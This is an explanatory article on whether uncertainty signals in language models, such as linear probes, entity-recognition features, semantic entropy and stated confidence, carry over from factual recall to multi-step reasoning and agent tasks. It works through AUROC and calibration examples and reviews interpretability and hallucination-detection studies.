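# Do uncertainty signals for facts carry over to reasoning and planning in language models?

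## What an uncertainty signal is and what it would mean for one to transfer

A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Some of what it writes is false, and usually reads as fluently as what is true. An uncertainty signal is any quantity, taken from inside the model or from its output, that tends to be higher when the output is wrong. Operators can use these signals to decide when to withhold an answer, look something up or refer the question to a person.

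Most of these signals come from work on short questions. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) surveys the field and concludes that researchers built its methods almost entirely for one question with one answer. The same models now increasingly act as agents, which plan, call software tools and take many steps before anyone checks a result. Does a signal that detects facts a model lacks also detect faulty derivations, bad plans and agent runs that are likely to fail? The answer depends partly on experimental results and partly on what "the same signal" means.

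### Signals inside the model

A language model processes text through a stack of layers. At each layer, it represents each token as a list of numbers, typically thousands long, called the hidden state. One can picture the hidden state as a point in a space with one dimension for each number. A property of the text, such as whether it is in French, may vary along a line through that space, which researchers call a direction.

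A probe is a small classifier that reads a property from hidden states. The usual, linear kind computes

p = σ(w·h + b)

Here h is the hidden state, w is a list of weights of the same length, w·h is the sum of their entry-by-entry products, and b is a constant. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, so p is 0.5 when z is 0, 0.88 when z is 2, and 0.12 when z is −2. To train a probe for errors, a researcher asks the model many questions, stores h for each, marks each answer right or wrong, and fits w and b so that p is high for the wrong answers. This training does not change the model. What p measures depends on the probe's purpose. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) uses p for the probability that an answer is correct. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*,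 use the same formula for the probability that a token belongs to a made-up name, date or citation.

*No Answer Needed* (Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues, 2025) uses an even simpler method to find w. It averages the hidden states of questions the model answers correctly and subtracts the average for questions it gets wrong. Suppose hidden states had only two entries, with an average of (4, −1) for the correct group and (1, 3) for the other. Then w is (3, −4), and the midpoint between the groups is (2.5, 1). A new question whose hidden state is (4, 0) lies 1.7 units from the midpoint along w, towards the correct group, so the model will probably get it right. Cencerrado and colleagues take the hidden state at the last token of the question, before the model has written anything, while Obeso and colleagues read it at each token of the answer as it appears.

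If a probe can predict a model's upcoming errors, the hidden state contains information about them, but this doesn't show that the model uses that information or what the information is about. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between public content, which is features of the question that any model reading it could represent, such as its subject, and private content, which is states specific to this model, such as whether it retrieved something from memory. A probe can predict errors from either, and we can't tell which from its score alone.

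Sparse-autoencoder features are directions that researchers find without labelling any answers right or wrong. They train a second network to convert each hidden state into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, and then rebuild the hidden state from that list. Each entry has its own direction, and the rebuilt hidden state is a weighted sum of the directions whose entries are not zero. Training penalises both inaccurate rebuilding and the number of nonzero entries. Researchers then look at which texts activate each feature. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found features this way that activate on names the model cannot recall facts about. Researchers can also test whether a feature affects the model's behaviour by adding its direction to the hidden state.

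### Signals in the output

Before generating each token, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Token entropy, H = −Σ p log p summed over these candidates, measures how spread out the probabilities are. With natural logarithms, two candidates at 50% each give an entropy of 0.69, while candidates at 99% and 1% give 0.06. *From Critic to Confidence* (2026) scores a whole answer by averaging H over its tokens.

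Token entropy does not distinguish uncertainty about wording from uncertainty about substance. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) designed a measure to fix this in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. They sample several answers to the same question, group those that imply each other, and compute the entropy over the groups. If ten samples are "Paris" four times, "It's Paris" three times and "France's capital Paris" three times, the entropy over the strings is 1.09, but the semantic entropy is zero because all ten have the same meaning. If six of ten answers about the target of the cancer drug sotorasib name one variant of a protein and four name another, the semantic entropy is 0.67, and at least four of the answers must be wrong.

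Semantic entropy therefore detects answers that are arbitrary, meaning that another draw would have produced a different one. If a model makes the same mistake ten times out of ten, its semantic entropy is zero. Farquhar and colleagues explicitly target errors that arise from missing knowledge and set aside systematic reasoning failures, which they treat as a different mechanism with similar symptoms.

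The last and simplest signal is stated confidence, the probability or yes/no judgement that a model gives in words when asked whether it will be, or was, right. It needs no access to hidden states and almost no extra computation. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, note that it is widely used with models whose internals are closed to outsiders. But stated confidence is itself generated text, and Lin and colleagues point out that the numbers could match success rates on average without reflecting the model's internal state on a particular question.

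### Ranking and calibration

An uncertainty signal can be judged on two separate properties, ranking and calibration. A signal ranks well if it scores wrong answers above right ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the probability that a random failure scores higher than a random success, with ties counting half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1.0 is perfect. A signal is calibrated if its stated probabilities match actual rates. For example, 30% of the answers given a 30% probability of error should be wrong.

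Suppose a model answers five questions, two of them wrongly, and three signals each give a probability that the answer is wrong.

| Answer | Outcome | Signal A | Signal B | Signal C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | wrong | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.40 |
| 2 | right | 0.70 | 0.93 | 0.40 |
| 3 | wrong | 0.60 | 0.98 | 0.40 |
| 4 | right | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| 5 | right | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| AUROC | | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

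Two wrong answers and three right ones make six pairs. Signal A ranks answer 1, which is wrong, above all three right answers. It ranks answer 3, the other wrong one, above answers 4 and 5 but below answer 2. Five of the six pairs are therefore in the proper order, or 0.83. If answers 2 and 3 had tied, that pair would have counted as half, and the result would have been 5.5 out of six, or 0.92.

Signal B ranks every pair correctly, but its probabilities are far too high. It gives the answers an average error probability of 94% when only 40% are wrong. (Five answers are too few to judge calibration, so this example assumes the same pattern over five hundred.) An operator who withheld every answer that B rated more likely wrong than right would withhold all of them. Expected calibration error, a common measure of this problem, sorts answers into bins by stated probability and averages the gap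 between stated and actual error rates, weighting each bin by its size. All of B's values fall between 0.90 and 1, so with bins of that width they share a single bin, and the expected calibration error is 54 points. Signal C is perfectly calibrated, since 40% of the answers it marks at 40% are wrong, but it doesn't help identify which ones.

AUROC cannot detect what is wrong with B because it depends only on the order of the scores. As Cencerrado and colleagues note, any rescaling that preserves the order leaves it unchanged. A probe transferred to an easier or harder kind of task may keep its ranking but lose its calibration, because its constant b partly reflects how often the model failed on the training questions.

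### From recalling a fact to running an agent

The tasks can be roughly ordered from simple to complex. The simplest is factual recall, which is answering from a stored fact with no intermediate steps. "In which country is the city of Hungerford located?" is an example from the test sets of Cencerrado and colleagues. The next is single-step arithmetic, such as adding 5 and 2. The model may compute the answer or may have stored it, so this task is less clearly separate from recall than it looks.

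Multi-step reasoning reaches an answer through intermediate results, any of which can be wrong. In one well-known school problem, Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May. To find the total of 72, the solver first has to work out that she sold 24 in May.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) defines planning as deciding what steps to take and in what order, and execution as carrying them out. In its example of booking a flight, the plan is to check each flight's times, baggage rules and reviews, apply any discounts, then choose by cost and travel time. At the top of the ladder are agent runs. A run is one attempt by an agent at one task, from first action to outcome. It normally includes planning and reasoning, but the agent also searches, clicks and pays in an environment that responds, and has to deal with the results.

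Failure works differently on these rungs. If a model has no stored fact about Hungerford, the fact is already missing when the question ends, and a probe that reads the hidden state at that point could detect that. If a model writes that half of 48 is 26 and concludes that Natalia sold 74 clips, it isn't missing a fact, and on another attempt at the same question it might well have written 24. When the question ended, perhaps nothing was wrong yet, or the model was only somewhat prone to slip. The actual error arose partway through the answer.

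In planning and agent tasks, a wrong step and a failed task are different events, so a signal for one may not be a signal for the other. A plan can fail even when the agent carries out every step correctly. For example, an agent that discards expensive flights before applying discounts may discard the one that would have been cheapest, though no individual step looks suspicious. The fault may also lie outside the model, as when a tool returns stale data, which the model's hidden states before the call cannot reveal. Errors also differ in how serious they are. Lin and colleagues contrast opening the wrong file, which an agent can easily undo, with sending an email to the wrong recipient.

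A task can be likely to fail even when each of its steps is likely to succeed. Suppose a task has 20 steps, each succeeds 95% of the time independently of the others, and a single error ruins the result. The chance that all 20 succeed is 0.95^20, or about 36%. About 40% of attempts have their first error in the first ten steps and another 24% in the last ten. Sinha and colleagues give the general rule that the chance of complete success falls to s after ln(s)/ln(p) steps, where p is the success rate per step. For s = 0.5 and p = 0.95 that is 13.5, so an attempt is more likely than not to have failed by step 14. At 99% per step the same point comes at step 69, a figure that *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) also uses to illustrate the effect.

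Every attempt starts from the same question and therefore the same hidden state. A score read at that point is identical for the 36 attempts in a hundred that will succeed and the 64 that will fail, so its AUROC among them is 0.5, however good the probe. The score could still be perfectly calibrated if it gave each attempt a 64% chance of failure. Only a signal read during the attempt, after the slip, could tell the attempts apart. So it matters a great deal whether a published AUROC is computed among attempts at one task (within-task AUROC) or across attempts at many tasks (pooled AUROC).

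The 36% figure is a baseline that assumes steps are independent, the error rate stays constant and the model never repairs a mistake, so real agents will depart from it. Lin and colleagues illustrate the effect of dependence with a two-step task in which a single coin toss settles both steps. Each step succeeds half the time, so a signal that gives each step 50% is calibrated. Multiplying the two gives 25% for the whole task, but the true chance is 50% if both steps succeed on heads, and zero if one needs heads and the other tails. Multiplying each step's chance of success given that all earlier steps succeeded always gives the correct figure. When steps tend to succeed together, the simple product is too low. Good calibration on individual steps therefore does not guarantee good calibration on whole runs.

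### Three senses of transfer

The strictest sense is direct transfer, in which a probe trained on facts works on reasoning with the same w and b. Researchers have tried this on mathematics problems, but Lin and colleagues found no study that tests whether a probe trained on factual questions can predict the correctness of actions in long tool-using runs.

Transfer of method is a weaker condition. It means that the same kind of probe works on reasoning once someone retrains it on reasoning examples, possibly with an entirely different w. Transfer of behaviour concerns what the model does rather than what an outsider can read from it. It means that the model hedges or abstains on reasoning it will get wrong, as it does on facts it lacks.

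Answering "no" to one of these questions doesn't settle the others. In the earlier example of hidden states with two entries, the first entry might drop when a fact is missing and the second when a sum goes wrong. A probe trained on facts will then put all its weight on the first entry and do no better than guessing on sums. If it is retrained on sums, it will move its weight to the second entry and may do very well, in which case direct transfer fails but transfer of method succeeds. The reverse is less likely but possible. A retrained probe can fail because there were too few labelled reasoning attempts, while a probe trained on plentiful trivia works adequately. Given enough examples, retraining should do at least as well. Behaviour can also differ from what a probe finds. A model may sound equally confident in all its derivations even when a probe can distinguish the good ones from the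 bad, or it may hedge on every long problem simply because it is long, with no internal sign of error.

There are three competing views of the evidence. The first is that hidden states carry a general sign of error, so a probe trained on facts will also detect wrong reasoning. The work of Obeso and colleagues supports this view. The second, which Cencerrado and colleagues favour, is that each kind of task has its own signal, which a probe has to learn separately. The third, which draws on Ashuach and colleagues, is that a probe on reasoning tasks measures how hard the problem is, which could be read equally well from another model's hidden states.

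## How language models register that they do not know a fact

The idea that a language model has a specific internal marker for missing facts goes back to Ferrando and colleagues, who published a paper in November 2024 on their search for one. They asked what happens inside a model when it reads the name of a person, film, city or song it can recall nothing about, and whether this affects the model's choice to answer or decline.

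### Features for known and unknown names

For the search, Ferrando and colleagues sorted names into two groups by what the model could recall. They took the names of basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and had the model finish sentences such as "The movie 12 Angry Men was directed by". They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if it got every one wrong, and they discarded the rest. The sorting is rough, because a model can guess right about a player it knows nothing about, or miss the few facts tested while knowing others.

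They then recorded the hidden state at the last token of each name and passed it through sparse autoencoders already available for every layer of Gemma 2, Google's family of small open models. For each feature they computed a separation score,

s = f(unknown) − f(known)

where f is the share of names in a group on which the feature is active at all. A feature active on 80% of unknown names and 10% of known ones scores 0.7. (For features that mark known names, the subtraction runs the other way.) A high score could still come from something trivial, such as a feature for obscure sportsmen. So they computed the score separately for players, films, cities and songs, kept each feature's lowest result, and picked the feature whose lowest result was highest. They also excluded any feature active on more than 2% of tokens in random text.

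In the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2, scores rose through the early layers, peaked around layer 9 of 26 and then levelled off. The 9-billion-parameter version and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B gave similar results. One of the highest-scoring known-name features is active on "Michael Jordan", "12 Angry Men" and "Yellow Submarine". Its unknown-name counterpart is active on "Michael Joordan", "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine". As a check, the researchers tested the features on the titles of 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. The unknown-name features were active on these titles more often than the known-name features were.

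Ferrando and colleagues tested whether these features influence behaviour by adding the features' directions to the hidden state, a technique known as steering. They put 100 questions about unknown names to the chat version of the smaller Gemma 2, whose developers had trained it to decline some questions it could not answer. The model declined some of the 100 questions without steering and nearly all of them when the researchers added the unknown-name direction. Refusals fell sharply when they instead altered the model's weights so that no layer could write along that direction. Adding the known-name direction lowered refusals only slightly overall, but it could make the model invent answers. For example, the model normally declined a question about Wilson Brown, a basketball player who does not exist, but made up an answer under steering. The effects were weaker in the two larger models.

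The autoencoders were trained on the base model, before it had any training to decline questions. The distinction between known and unknown names must therefore have existed before chat training, which seems to have linked refusal to it.

The same directions also affect recall. In Gemma 2, early attention heads (components that copy information from one token position to another) gather information about a name at its last token, and later heads carry facts from there to the position where the answer begins. The later heads attend more strongly to known names than to unknown ones. Adding the unknown-name direction weakened this attention, even for known names, and adding the known-name direction strengthened it.

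A model may recognize a film's name and know many facts about it, but still not know who composed its music. Ferrando and colleagues ran a second search at a fixed token between the question and the answer, using only questions that the model answered rather than declined. They compared each feature's average activation before right and wrong answers, and again kept the one that best separated the two across all the kinds of name. In an older 2-billion-parameter Gemma, this "uncertainty" feature predicted wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.73. In ordinary text, it is active on phrases about things undisclosed or undecided, such as a fire whose cause is still under investigation. It is the most general signal in their work and the least tied to names, but they tested it only on the same kind of factual question.

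### A refusal that recognition switches off

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic described a circuit in the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku model that explains both why it declines to answer some questions and why it makes up answers to others. They traced which features raised or lowered the activity of others on individual prompts, and concluded that the model declines to answer by default.

Suppose a user asks which sport Michael Batkin plays, and the model has no facts about anyone with that name. The question-and-answer format activates a group of "can't answer" features whatever the question is. Features for unfamiliar names also make the model less likely to answer. Features for sport make it more likely to name one, but their effect is weaker, so the model apologises. If the user asks about Michael Jordan instead, features for known names and known answers suppress the "can't answer" group,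 and the model replies "basketball".

To test this, the researchers activated the known-answer features on the Batkin question, and the model named a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. When they suppressed those features on the Jordan question, the model sometimes produced words such as "Hypothetical" instead of naming a sport.

The circuit can fail to produce a refusal when a name is familiar but the model lacks the requested fact. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous paper on image recognition that he did not write. The known-name features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan, and they suppressed the "can't answer" group. Suppressing the known-name features strongly enough restored the refusal. When asked about a less famous researcher, the model answered that it couldn't confidently name a paper. On this account,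 the name's familiarity suppresses the refusal, and the model usually, but not always, has stored facts about a familiar name.

Contrary to expectations, activating the unfamiliar-name features on the Jordan question did not produce a refusal, and the interventions that did work needed strengths far above the features' usual values. The researchers took these results as a sign that they had found only part of the mechanism.

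### What replications confirmed and what they corrected

Later tests support the finding that some internal features distinguish known from unknown names. In *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, Che and Li (2026) reran the published Gemma 2 features on 800 held-out names and found AUROCs of 0.87 for the known-name feature and 0.75 for the unknown-name feature. In *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration*, Vicentino studied Qwen3.6-27B, a much larger model trained to reason, and found a feature that separates known from unknown names with an AUROC of 0.81, again in the middle layers. An ordinary probe did at least as well, with an AUROC of 0.89.

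In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) compared questions about real things with questions about invented ones, such as the capital of Norlandia. A probe on Gemma 2 2B told them apart perfectly from layer 5 on, but invented names often look invented, so this result makes the probe look better than it is. Stronger evidence comes from a single attention head that separated obscure real entities from common ones with an AUROC of 0.99. The signal therefore varies with how familiar a name is to the model, rather than indicating whether the thing exists. Some of the signal is present before any layer has run, since the length of a name's input vector alone separated real names from invented ones with 83% accuracy.

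The causal claim needs more correction. Che and Li reproduced the steering effect, with refusals on 400 questions about unknown names rising from 33% to 79%. But the published steering pushes the unknown-name feature far beyond any value it takes on ordinary text. When they instead set the feature to a high but natural value at the name's last token, near the 95th percentile of its usual activations, refusals changed by 1.5 percentage points, indistinguishable from no change. They also paired 148 questions about unknown names with matching questions about known ones, and Gemma declined the unknown-name questions about 28 percentage points more often. Copying the feature's value from each unknown-name question into its known-name partner reproduced only 12% of that gap, and the uncertainty interval included zero.

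Another of their tests used names with aliases. For example, the model answered questions about the game "Battlefield Play4Free" better than the same questions about "BFP4F". Across 500 such pairs, accuracy was 11 points higher with the common name. Copying the whole hidden state from the common name to the alias recovered nearly all of this gain, but copying only the known-name feature recovered none of it. So the hidden state at the name holds information that matters for recall, but the known-name feature carries little of it.

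A broader direction does better, though not consistently. Che and Li took the difference between the average hidden states of known and unknown names, and swapped values along that direction. In Llama 3.1 8B, giving known names the unknown value reproduced 89% of the gap in refusals, but giving unknown names the known value removed only 7%. In Gemma 2, the figures were 27% and 61%. Llama may have other routes that carry the same information and compensate when one is blocked. A single direction at a single token does not account for the whole behaviour in either model.

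Galeone and colleagues reached a related result through geometry. In Gemma 2 2B, the direction that best detected invented names was at about 83 degrees to the direction that produced refusals, which is nearly a right angle. Amplifying a feature that fires on unrecognised names, by up to fifty times, did not change refusals. Adding the average difference between invented and real names, which separates the two perfectly, made the model invent more. The angle was similar across four models, and in Gemma it was almost the same before and after chat training. Steering worked no better in Vicentino's tests on the larger Qwen model. Changing the best single feature did not make refusals better match what the model knew, and removing 200 features at once raised the rate of false answers about names it knew from 62% to 77%.

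In *Where Confabulation Lives*, Ardoin, Cai and Wunder changed how a model behaves towards unknown entities by steering along directions linked to invention. This shows that steering has an effect, but not that the model normally uses the same directions to decide.

Not every model declines by default. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) put 784 questions to Qwen3-1.7B and found that it attempts an answer unless something stops it, the reverse of Anthropic's account. All 147 of its refusals came on questions about events after its training data ended. Nearly all of those questions name a year, so the date seems to trigger the refusals. A search through 32,768 features found several that mark refusal but none that marks made-up answers. Llama 3.2 3B, by contrast, declined 97.5% of the post-cutoff questions that it did not answer correctly. Kazei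 attributes the difference to how developers train each model after its initial training on text.

Kazei's steering experiments also show that a model can open with refusal wording and then answer anyway. Steering towards refusal made 97% of the model's wrong answers open with such wording, typically "As of", but turned only 30% into actual refusals. Forcing those opening words without changing the hidden state had about the same result. Steering the other way turned most refusals into wrong answers and left right answers almost intact. The steering direction controls how the reply begins, but what follows depends on whether the model has the fact.

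It is also unclear how much the hidden state adds to what the question alone reveals. A classifier that sees only the question's text, topic and expected difficulty can already predict many errors. On a standard set of trivia about entities of varying popularity, Kazei found that a probe of the hidden state beat the best such classifier by only 4 percentage points of accuracy on Qwen3-1.7B, but by 25 points on Llama 3.2 3B. Model size doesn't explain the difference, since the margin was only 6 points on a Qwen model larger than that Llama model. The reason may be that Llama's developers trained it to decline questions it confidently gets wrong, but Kazei did not test this directly.

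### Wrong answers about familiar names

The Karpathy case suggests a general weakness. If the signal responds to recognition, it should miss errors about things the model knows well. Cheang, Chan and colleagues tested this in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) by sorting false answers by how they arise.

A model that has learned nothing about Brenda Johnston may still complete "Brenda Johnston was born in the city of" with "Portland", a wrong answer that hardly depends on her name. Completing the same sentence about Barack Obama with "Chicago" is also wrong, but this answer draws on a real and strong association between Obama and the city. Researchers call fluent false output hallucination. Cheang and colleagues call the first example an unassociated hallucination and the second an associated one.

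To sort errors automatically, they blocked the model's attention to the name and measured how much its predictions for the next word changed. They labelled an error associated if the change was larger than the average for correct answers, and unassociated otherwise. On 12,293 prompts, Llama 3 8B gave 3,506 correct answers and made 1,406 associated and 7,381 unassociated errors. The cutoff is somewhat arbitrary, because many correct answers must also fall below it. It also guarantees that associated errors resemble correct answers in how much they rely on attention to the name, so the researchers looked at other parts of the computation too. Disturbing the hidden states at the name, or at the last token of the prompt, had similar effects on associated errors and correct answers, and much weaker effects on unassociated errors.

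Probes detected unassociated errors much better than associated ones. A probe on the last token's hidden state separated unassociated errors from correct answers with an AUROC of 0.93, but associated errors with only 0.69 (0.92 and 0.63 in Mistral 7B, a model of similar size). Using the probability the model gave to its answer, the AUROC was 0.86 for unassociated errors and 0.49 for associated ones, the latter no better than guessing. The number of monthly visits to the subject's Wikipedia page, which requires no access to the model, scored 0.87 and 0.48. So a crude measure of fame achieves most of the probe's performance on unassociated errors.

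A subject's popularity also affects which errors occur. For the least popular subjects, 94% of answers were unassociated errors and 1% were associated errors. For the most popular, 34% were unassociated errors and 14% were associated errors, so nearly three in ten errors were associated ones, which probes detect poorly. People probably ask more about well-known subjects than obscure ones. If so, a test built from obscure names will overstate how useful a probe is in practice.

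Training a model to decline had the same limit. Cheang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on 1,000 unassociated errors paired with refusals and 1,000 correct answers left unchanged. The model then declined 82% of new questions of the unassociated kind, but only 28% of those that had led to associated errors, about the same as the 29.5% it declined among questions it had answered correctly. Training on associated errors instead raised the refusal rate for those questions to only 33%.

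### Wrong answers when the model knows the facts

An associated error may still come from a missing fact. For example, the model may not have stored Obama's birthplace and may answer with a city associated with him. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) ruled this out by checking separately whether the model knew the relevant facts. They wrote 2,925 questions about pairs of similar scientists. Each question gives a description that fits both scientists, adds one decisive detail that excludes one of them, and asks which scientist is being described. One question describes a physicist who made major contributions but did not formulate special relativity, and offers Enrico Fermi and Albert Einstein as answers. The model is given only the scientists' names and has to recall the facts about them. In separate prompts, the researchers asked the model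 two factual questions about the decisive detail, one for each scientist.

Claude Sonnet 4.6, set to think briefly, chose the wrong scientist 699 times. In 424 of those cases (60.66%), it had answered both factual questions correctly. In 1.29%, it had answered both incorrectly. The table gives the results for all eight settings that Hu and colleagues tested.

| Model and setting | Wrong choices | Both facts known | Wrong choices when both known | Share of wrong choices with both known |
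|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, low thinking | 23.9% | 76.3% | 19.0% | 60.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high thinking | 6.2% | 86.3% | 2.6% | 36.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, chat | 37.2% | 59.5% | 34.5% | 55.1% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, reasoning | 10.6% | 79.3% | 6.0% | 45.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, low thinking | 2.5% | 97.1% | 2.0% | 78.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, high thinking | 3.2% | 97.7% | 2.6% | 80.4% |
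| GPT-5.2, low thinking | 11.8% | 85.5% | 7.9% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2, high thinking | 10.3% | 87.0% | 6.3% | 53.0% |

Gemini made few errors, but its figure in the last column is the highest (80%) because it knew both facts for nearly every question. The fourth column is a fairer measure. Claude with brief thinking had an error rate of 19% when it knew both facts and 40% when it missed at least one, so knowledge clearly helps but still leaves many errors. More thinking cut the 19% to 2.6%, and giving the model both scientists' profiles in the prompt cut its overall error rate to 0.17%. A model can also get a factual question right by luck, so the true share of errors made with full knowledge is probably a little lower than the table shows.

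Fame does not explain these errors, since every model did better on the 61% of questions where the wrong scientist was the more famous one than on the rest. Hu and colleagues suggest that a strong association between a person and an award, institution or field overrides the decisive detail. Their evidence is only behavioural, because they could not examine the models' internals or training data.

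They did test detectors on an open model, Llama 3.1 8B. Three methods that read hidden states reached AUROCs between 0.57 and 0.66. Semantic entropy reached 0.53, because the wrong choices were often confident and stable, so resampling revealed little. On questions where the model could demonstrably recall both facts, the best hidden-state method reached 0.73, which shows some signal but is much lower than the 0.93 that Cheang and colleagues obtained on unassociated errors.

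The same pattern appears in questions that need no special knowledge. Hu and colleagues also wrote 500 everyday questions in the style of a well-known puzzle, which asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Many models advise walking, even though the car has to be there. Claude got 16% of the 500 questions wrong, and DeepSeek got 36% wrong.

### Why recognition does not check a step

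These last errors are already small failures of reasoning, and they contain little that a signal for missing facts could detect. The features that Ferrando and colleagues found track how familiar a name is and whether the model can recall facts about it, because the team selected them by that contrast. Anthropic's circuit likewise allows an answer when the model recognises a name or topic. Neither procedure compares valid inferences with invalid ones.

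In the earlier example, a model writes that half of 48 is 26. Every token in that line is common, and the error lies in the relation between the two numbers, so there is no reason to expect a feature for unfamiliar names to respond differently to 26 than to the correct answer, 24. The feature could also give a false alarm. If the girl selling the clips had an invented name, it would presumably become active, although the arithmetic would be no harder.

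Ferrando and colleagues noted that the self-knowledge they found might be specific to factual recall. Other signals learned from facts are less closely tied to names, such as the uncertainty feature from the same paper and the direction that Cencerrado and colleagues fitted to right and wrong trivia answers. If a signal learned from facts does detect bad reasoning, it will have to be one of this broader kind.

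## The view that one signal covers both facts and reasoning

Obeso and colleagues trained a probe to detect made-up names, dates and citations in long factual answers. They then ran it, unchanged, on solutions to mathematics problems, and it ranked wrong solutions above right ones with an AUROC of about 0.85. This result, from September 2025, is the main evidence that hidden states carry a general sign of error. (Cencerrado and colleagues got the opposite result with a direction fitted to trivia and tried on school mathematics, perhaps because they read the hidden state at a different moment.)

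### How the probe learns from facts

Obeso and colleagues built their training material from LongFact, a set of 2,280 requests for detailed factual answers, and added about ten times as many new requests on specialised topics, famous people, research literature and court cases. Each request asked for as many specific names, numbers and dates as possible, to give a model many chances to invent something. Claude 4 Sonnet then searched the web for the names, dates, quantities and citations in each answer, and the researchers labelled every item it could not support as made up. These labels are noisy, since a person who checked 50 items agreed with the label on 84% of them. When the researchers planted 904 errors in passages, the procedure found 81% of them and wrongly flagged 16% of the unaltered items.

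The probe computes σ(w·h + b) at every token, using a layer 95% of the way through the model (layer 30 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B). A marked item is often longer than the error in it. In a false "born in 2002", perhaps only the final "02" is wrong, and a probe that had to score every token highly would learn to flag harmless words such as "born". The researchers therefore chose w and b to minimise

L = (1 − ω) Σ c·BCE(y, p) + ω Σ BCE(y, max p)

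The left sum is over tokens and the right sum is over marked items, where max p is the highest score of any token in the item. The label y is 1 for made-up items and 0 otherwise. BCE, or binary cross-entropy, is −ln p when y is 1 and −ln(1 − p) when y is 0. The weight c is 10 for tokens inside marked items and 1 elsewhere. During training, ω rises from 0 to 1, so the emphasis moves from individual tokens to the highest-scoring token of each item.

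Suppose a made-up date has three tokens, which the probe scores 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9. The token-by-token loss (ignoring c) is 2.30 + 1.61 + 0.11 = 4.02, and reducing it involves raising the scores on the harmless tokens too. The span-maximum loss is only 0.11, because one high score is enough. If the date is real, the same scores give a span-maximum loss of 2.30, and the probe has to keep all three scores low to avoid it. The probe therefore learns to produce a sharp peak where an item goes wrong.

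The training set held about 25,000 answers from five models. The two main models were Llama 3.1 8B, which supplied 8,000 long answers and 2,000 trivia answers, and Llama 3.3 70B, which supplied 8,000 long answers and 1,000 trivia answers. The other three supplied 2,000 long answers each. For trivia, the researchers kept only questions that a model got right all five times or wrong all five times. Some of the long answers were about mathematics, but the requests were for facts about the subject, not solutions to problems.

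### The result on mathematics

The test used 500 problems from MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics. Each Llama model wrote one solution per problem, always choosing the most probable next token, and another language model judged the final answer. Since a solution has no marked items, Obeso and colleagues used the highest token score as the score for the whole solution. The table gives AUROCs for their probe and for several signals that need no training. The version of the probe with adapters also trains small additions to the model's weights, so it slightly changes the hidden states it reads.

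| Signal | 8B: LongFact | 8B: trivia | 8B: MATH | 70B: LongFact | 70B: trivia | 70B: MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 0.854 | 0.918 | 0.845 | 0.867 | 0.948 | 0.864 |
| Probe with adapters | 0.894 | 0.965 | 0.885 | 0.905 | 0.983 | 0.875 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.719 | 0.910 | 0.852 | 0.714 | 0.810 | 0.793 |
| Token entropy | 0.742 | 0.938 | 0.782 | 0.712 | 0.842 | 0.689 |
| Perplexity (how improbable the chosen token was) | 0.760 | 0.902 | 0.714 | 0.706 | 0.812 | 0.780 |

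This is direct transfer in the strict sense, since w and b stayed the same. The linear probe's AUROC on MATH is within 0.01 of its AUROC on LongFact for both models. At a threshold that flags 10% of correct MATH solutions, the probe flags 57% of the 8B model's wrong solutions and 69% of the 70B model's. The LongFact and MATH figures are this close partly by coincidence, because one comes from ranking individual names and dates and the other from ranking whole solutions. Even so, a probe that had learned only to detect invented names should have done little better than chance on MATH.

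Obeso and colleagues write that their method does not target reasoning errors, but that the probe may have learned a broader signal of correctness than its training labels cover. They say that how far this generalises needs more study.

### Could the probe be catching wrong facts in the solutions?

A solution can go wrong because the model misremembers a fact, so the probe might succeed on MATH by finding those cases. Zeng, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *HalluGuard*, counted errors in 1,985 wrong answers to MATH-500, the same 500-problem subset. They classed 1,946 as reasoning errors and 19 as factual, and gave the shares as 98.1% and 1.9%. The numbers don't quite fit. The two counts add up to 1,965, and 19 is only 1.0% of 1,985. A factual count of 39 would complete the total and come to 2.0%, so the 19 is probably a slip. Either way, reasoning errors make up 98% or 99%. (On a set of general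 instructions, the share was 89%.)

Such a small share of factual errors could add little to the probe's AUROC. Suppose the probe ranked every solution with a factual error above every right solution, and did no better than guessing on the other wrong solutions. If 2% of the wrong solutions contained factual errors, its AUROC would be 0.02 × 1 + 0.98 × 0.5 = 0.51. Under the same assumptions, 69% of the wrong solutions would need to contain factual errors for the AUROC to reach 0.845.

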